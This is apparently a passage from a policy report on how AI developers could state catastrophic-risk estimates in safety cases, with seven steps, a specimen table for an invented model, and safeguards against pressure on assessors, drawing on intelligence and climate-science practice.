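A writer can put a central estimate, an upper bound and a worst-case scenario on one page without confusing readers if each has its own label. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence in a safety case, but two older fields, intelligence analysis and climate science, have written rules that mostly carry over. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the directive applies to all of them. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out similar rules for the scientists who write the climate panel's reports.

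### Seven steps

1. Name the decision, the period and the systems covered. "Is the model safe?" is not a decision, whereas "Should the company sell it next year without another safeguard?" is. The period matters because a risk of 8.5 in 10,000 a year is also a risk of about 1 in 14,000 a month, which sounds much smaller. Anthropic already does part of this. Each of its risk reports has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and covers every model on public release at that date and some internal ones.

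2. Give a central estimate and say whether it is the most-likely value, the median or the expected value. If there is room for only one, the expected value is the most useful, because it is very nearly the chance of a catastrophe in the period. A reviewer who also has the median and the 95th percentile can check it with the lognormal formula, and ask for an explanation if the two results are far apart.

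3. Give an upper bound and its confidence level. Barrett and colleagues suggest a form of words for the claim itself, that the probability of harm above a stated cost or number of deaths is "no more than Z%". The writer then has to add how confident the assessors are that this is true.

4. Describe the worst-case scenario separately, with a probability or an admission that nobody could estimate one. Even then, the writer can often give a ceiling. If the scenario is one of the catastrophes that the central estimate counts, it can't be more probable than all of them together. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise rating causes and effects separately. Assessors may be almost certain that a month without electricity would kill thousands of people, but have little idea whether attackers could bring it about.

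5. List each cautious and each optimistic assumption, with its effect on the result. "Refusals never stop an attacker" is only half an entry. The other half is how much lower the figures would be if refusals sometimes worked. ODNI similarly requires analysts to explain what happens to their judgement if an assumption turns out to be wrong.

6. State the safety margin, who chose it and why. The margin should stay out of the estimates. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a figure is high because the danger is high or because somebody was being careful, which was the difficulty with Anthropic's misalignment rating in August.

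7. Say what evidence would move each figure, and roughly how far. Some evidence moves only one of them. Better tests, for example, may lower the upper bound and leave the median where it was.

Congress asked EPA for much of this when it required central estimates, bounds and uncertainties for drinking water.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists both distinguish likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how good the evidence is). ODNI does not let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may think the attack is even less likely than the analyst believes.

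A risk report should put ratings such as "high confidence", which describe the evidence, on their own line. The two numbers in an upper bound, such as 95% and 3 in 1,000, can stay together because both are probabilities and neither is much use without the other.

IPCC authors rate confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and on how far experts agree, and the guidance warns against reading these ratings as probabilities. Anthropic uses some of the same words to describe levels of risk. A developer that had barely tested its model might have to report "very low" risk with "very low" confidence, meaning that it thinks the risk is small but has poor evidence for that estimate.

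Neither field's words for likelihood are much help with AI catastrophes. ODNI's lowest category, "remote" or "almost no chance", covers 1–5%, so all the figures in the first worked example fall below the scale. The IPCC's lowest, "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), includes both the median and the upper bound, so it doesn't distinguish them. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to these words when there is enough information, and ask authors to quantify the tails of a distribution where they can.

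### A specimen page

The table summarizes the risk from an invented model, Heron, in two ways, using the figures from the first worked example. A catastrophe here means a cyberattack that does at least $100 billion of damage. Both columns are based on the same facts, and nothing in the right-hand column is false.

| | Clear version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The company should not sell Heron without a second screening system. The upper bound is six times what the board allows. | The overall risk from Heron is very low. |
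| Decision | Whether to sell Heron from January to December 2027 without a second screening system, which would cost $50 million and prevent about 90% of catastrophes. | Whether Heron is safe to sell. |
| Central estimate | The median yearly rate of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The expected value is 8.5 in 10,000, so the chance of a catastrophe in 2027 is about 1 in 1,200. | The most likely yearly rate is 1.4 in a million. |
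| Upper bound | The assessors are 95% confident that the yearly rate is below 3 in 1,000. | The assessors are confident that the yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000. |
| Quality of evidence | Weak. Heron gave no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests, but the estimates rest mostly on the judgement of 12 assessors. | Heron gave no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests. |
| Worst-case scenario | Attackers shut down the power grids of several countries for a month. The assessors cannot give this its own probability, but the figures above include it. | Some people imagine attackers shutting down the grids of several countries for a month. This has never happened. |
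| Cautious assumption | Refusals never stop an attacker. If they stopped 40% of attacks, every figure would be 40% lower. | The assessors cautiously assumed that refusals never stop an attacker. |
| Optimistic assumption | There will be no more attackers than in 2026. If there were twice as many, every figure would double. | (No entry) |
| Safety margin | The board tolerates a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000, but requires the upper bound to be at most half of that in case the assessors missed a route to harm. It chose this margin in March 2026, before testing. | The board applies an appropriate safety margin. |
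| What would change the figures | If tests with better tools found little extra ability, the upper bound might fall to 1 in 1,000 and the expected value to 2.7 in 10,000, with the median unchanged. A serious attack using a similar model would raise all three. | The company will continue to monitor the risk. |

The upper bound is probably the most misleading entry. The assessors believe there is an 87% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, so "confident" is defensible. But 1 in 1,000 is also the rate the board tolerates, so a reader would conclude that Heron had passed. Heron's bound at the 95% level is three times that rate, or six times once the board's margin is included.

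Listing only the cautious assumption wrongly suggests that the true risk must be lower than the estimate. For example, if refusals stopped 40% of attacks but there were twice as many attackers as assumed, every figure would be 20% higher (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

The clear version leads the board to add the second screening system, which cuts every figure to about a tenth and brings the upper bound to 3 in 10,000, within the board's limit. The expected value supports the same choice, as it did for the identical safeguard in the earlier example. But if better tests lowered the expected value without the system to 2.7 in 10,000 and the upper bound to 1 in 1,000, the system would no longer justify its cost, yet the upper bound would still be twice the board's limit. The board would then have to decide which rule mattered more, and readers could see that it had made that choice.

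Anthropic included a similar summary table in its February report on sabotage. The table lists the model, how the company uses it, the safeguards and the plans for improving them, and ends with a rating in words, without a number.

Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures to show confidence to executives where possible. A chart for Heron would need a logarithmic scale, because the median would be almost indistinguishable from zero on a linear one.

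### Protection against pressure

None of this helps much if managers can adjust the entries after seeing the results. The confidence level is the easiest to adjust. Heron fails at 95%, but a manager who lowered the level to 85% could report an upper bound below 1 in 1,000. The board should therefore choose the kind of central estimate, the confidence level, the limit and the margin before testing begins, and publish them.

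Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise want authors to agree early on how they will reach a collective view. They warn that groups tend to converge on one opinion and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the figures in earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The survey METR proposed to Anthropic, in which staff could enter any percentage, would be one way to collect such estimates.

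Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a definition. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, and it listed both changes at the front of the August report. A developer could also publish its result under both the old and new definitions for one edition, so that readers would know how much of any change in a rating was due to the wording.

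The people who estimate a risk should also be separate from those who decide whether to accept it. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and also decide whether to deploy the model. An executive who wanted to release a model could ask for a more reassuring estimate instead of openly accepting a higher risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some board members, receive the report and the staff's comments afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case depends heavily on its models adding little to the risk from other developers' models. It would be safer to send the assessors' figures to the board unaltered, with the executives' reasons for proceeding in a separate note.

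Intelligence analysts face similar pressure from politicians who have already chosen a policy. ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a policy. Its ombuds, a senior official with no other job in the office, hears complaints in confidence. Anthropic's staff can complain anonymously, and at least one executive who receives the complaints does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But that process is for breaches of the company's policy, and pressuring someone to lower an estimate might not count as a breach.

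Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. This check is useful but not sufficient, since the August public version still contained the misleading phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" that Brinsa described.

### Outside review

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers can help, but readers need to know what the company allowed them to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review. If it had, the public might never have learned about the review.

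A veto can distort the record even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, three of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. Readers see eight reviews, and only one of them is critical.

METR had better terms for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Every outside review should include such a disclosure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

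Under its policy, Anthropic also discloses each redaction in its public risk reports, and asks reviewers whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matters to a disagreement. The policy requires a full review only in limited circumstances, but since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't replace an outside review, because the assessment is about Claude's own alignment.

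### Recording why a rating changed

A rating can change because the danger changed or because assessors learned more about it, corrected a mistake, or changed a definition or margin. In August, Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose to "low" because of new doubts, while its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose to "low" because of the filter gap that The Next Web reported. A reader could not tell from the words alone which change reflected new doubts and which reflected an old error.

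ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to the change. Where a report has numbers, the writer can state how much of the change came from each cause, for example if the next report on Heron raises the expected value slightly.

| Cause | Expected yearly rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Previous report | 8.5 |
| An upgrade made Heron better at planning attacks | +4.0 |
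| The assessors found that some requests had bypassed screening | +1.5 |
| Better tests reduced the uncertainty | −5.0 |
| New report | 9.0 |

The model became considerably more dangerous, but the totals changed little because better tests offset the increase.

When METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's February report, it published the original and the new version together, each with an appendix on the differences between them. Developers could do the same with their risk reports, so that readers can see what changed without relying on memory.

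### Do numbers give false precision?

A figure like 8.5 in 10,000 looks more precise than the evidence justifies. Assessors can fix this by rounding to "about 1 in 1,000", which would change few decisions. Replacing the number with "low" would only hide the imprecision, and the board would still have to compare the risk with its limit.

The objection is stronger when there is so little evidence that any number would be a guess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of loss-of-control risk from AI is so immature that it is hard to bound that risk confidently, even over a period of months. She also complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. The seven steps would help companies make such claims, but they wouldn't make the risk easier to bound.

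The IPCC matches the precision of its estimates to its evidence. It may give a full probability distribution, a range or only an order of magnitude. If it understands a process very poorly, it describes only the evidence and how far experts agree. AI assessors who cannot defend an upper bound should likewise leave that entry blank. The board should then treat the model as having failed any limit that requires an upper bound, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to know too little to set one.

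Assessors can also practise on questions that will soon have answers, such as how a new model will score on a test or how many jailbreaks outsiders will report in the next three months. If their 95% upper bounds are sound, about 1 in 20 should turn out too low. Five or more would be too low in only about 1 in 400 sets of 20 unrelated questions, so a result like that would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A good record on such questions is weaker evidence that the same person can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

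### Will people quote only the frightening figure?

Some people will quote only the higher number, as the CBS News headline about Hubinger's 10% shows. But people who want a model released have just as much reason to quote only the median.

Leaving out the worst-case figure may not work either. Sandia omitted the peak death tolls from its reactor study, but the public saw them anyway, nine days before the NRC explained how improbable they were.

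Sentences that stay accurate when quoted alone are more effective. Heron's assessors could write, "The chance of a catastrophe next year is about 1 in 1,200, and the yearly rate is very probably below 3 in 1,000." A journalist with room for only half of that would probably use the first half, which is the best single figure. The experiments on trust suggest that adding the range would reduce credibility only slightly, though nobody has tested ranges this wide.

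### Does publishing a bound invite lawsuits?

After a disaster, victims could use a published upper bound to argue that the developer knew of the danger. This extra legal risk falls mostly on companies that publish a figure and then ignore it. If Heron had refused to buy the second screening system, its page would be very damaging, because the refusal would probably fail Learned Hand's test for negligence. If Heron had bought the system, the page would help show that it had acted reasonably.

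Developers who avoided numbers have still been sued. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers new lawsuits over loss of control of AI. Claims Journal describes a suit, also from November 2026, in which nonprofits are trying to halt work on the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

Anthropic's prospectus gave frank warnings about risks, which Associated Press described, but the company still raised more than $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Investors might react more strongly to a warning that included a number, however.

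An honest company could still suffer if a jury mistook its upper bound for its estimate. Legislators could reduce that risk by restricting how victims' lawyers may use such figures in court. American law offers a precedent, since it generally does not let victims use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that owners are not afraid to make them. The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 protects developers only from the state's penalties for misleading statements, not from victims' claims.
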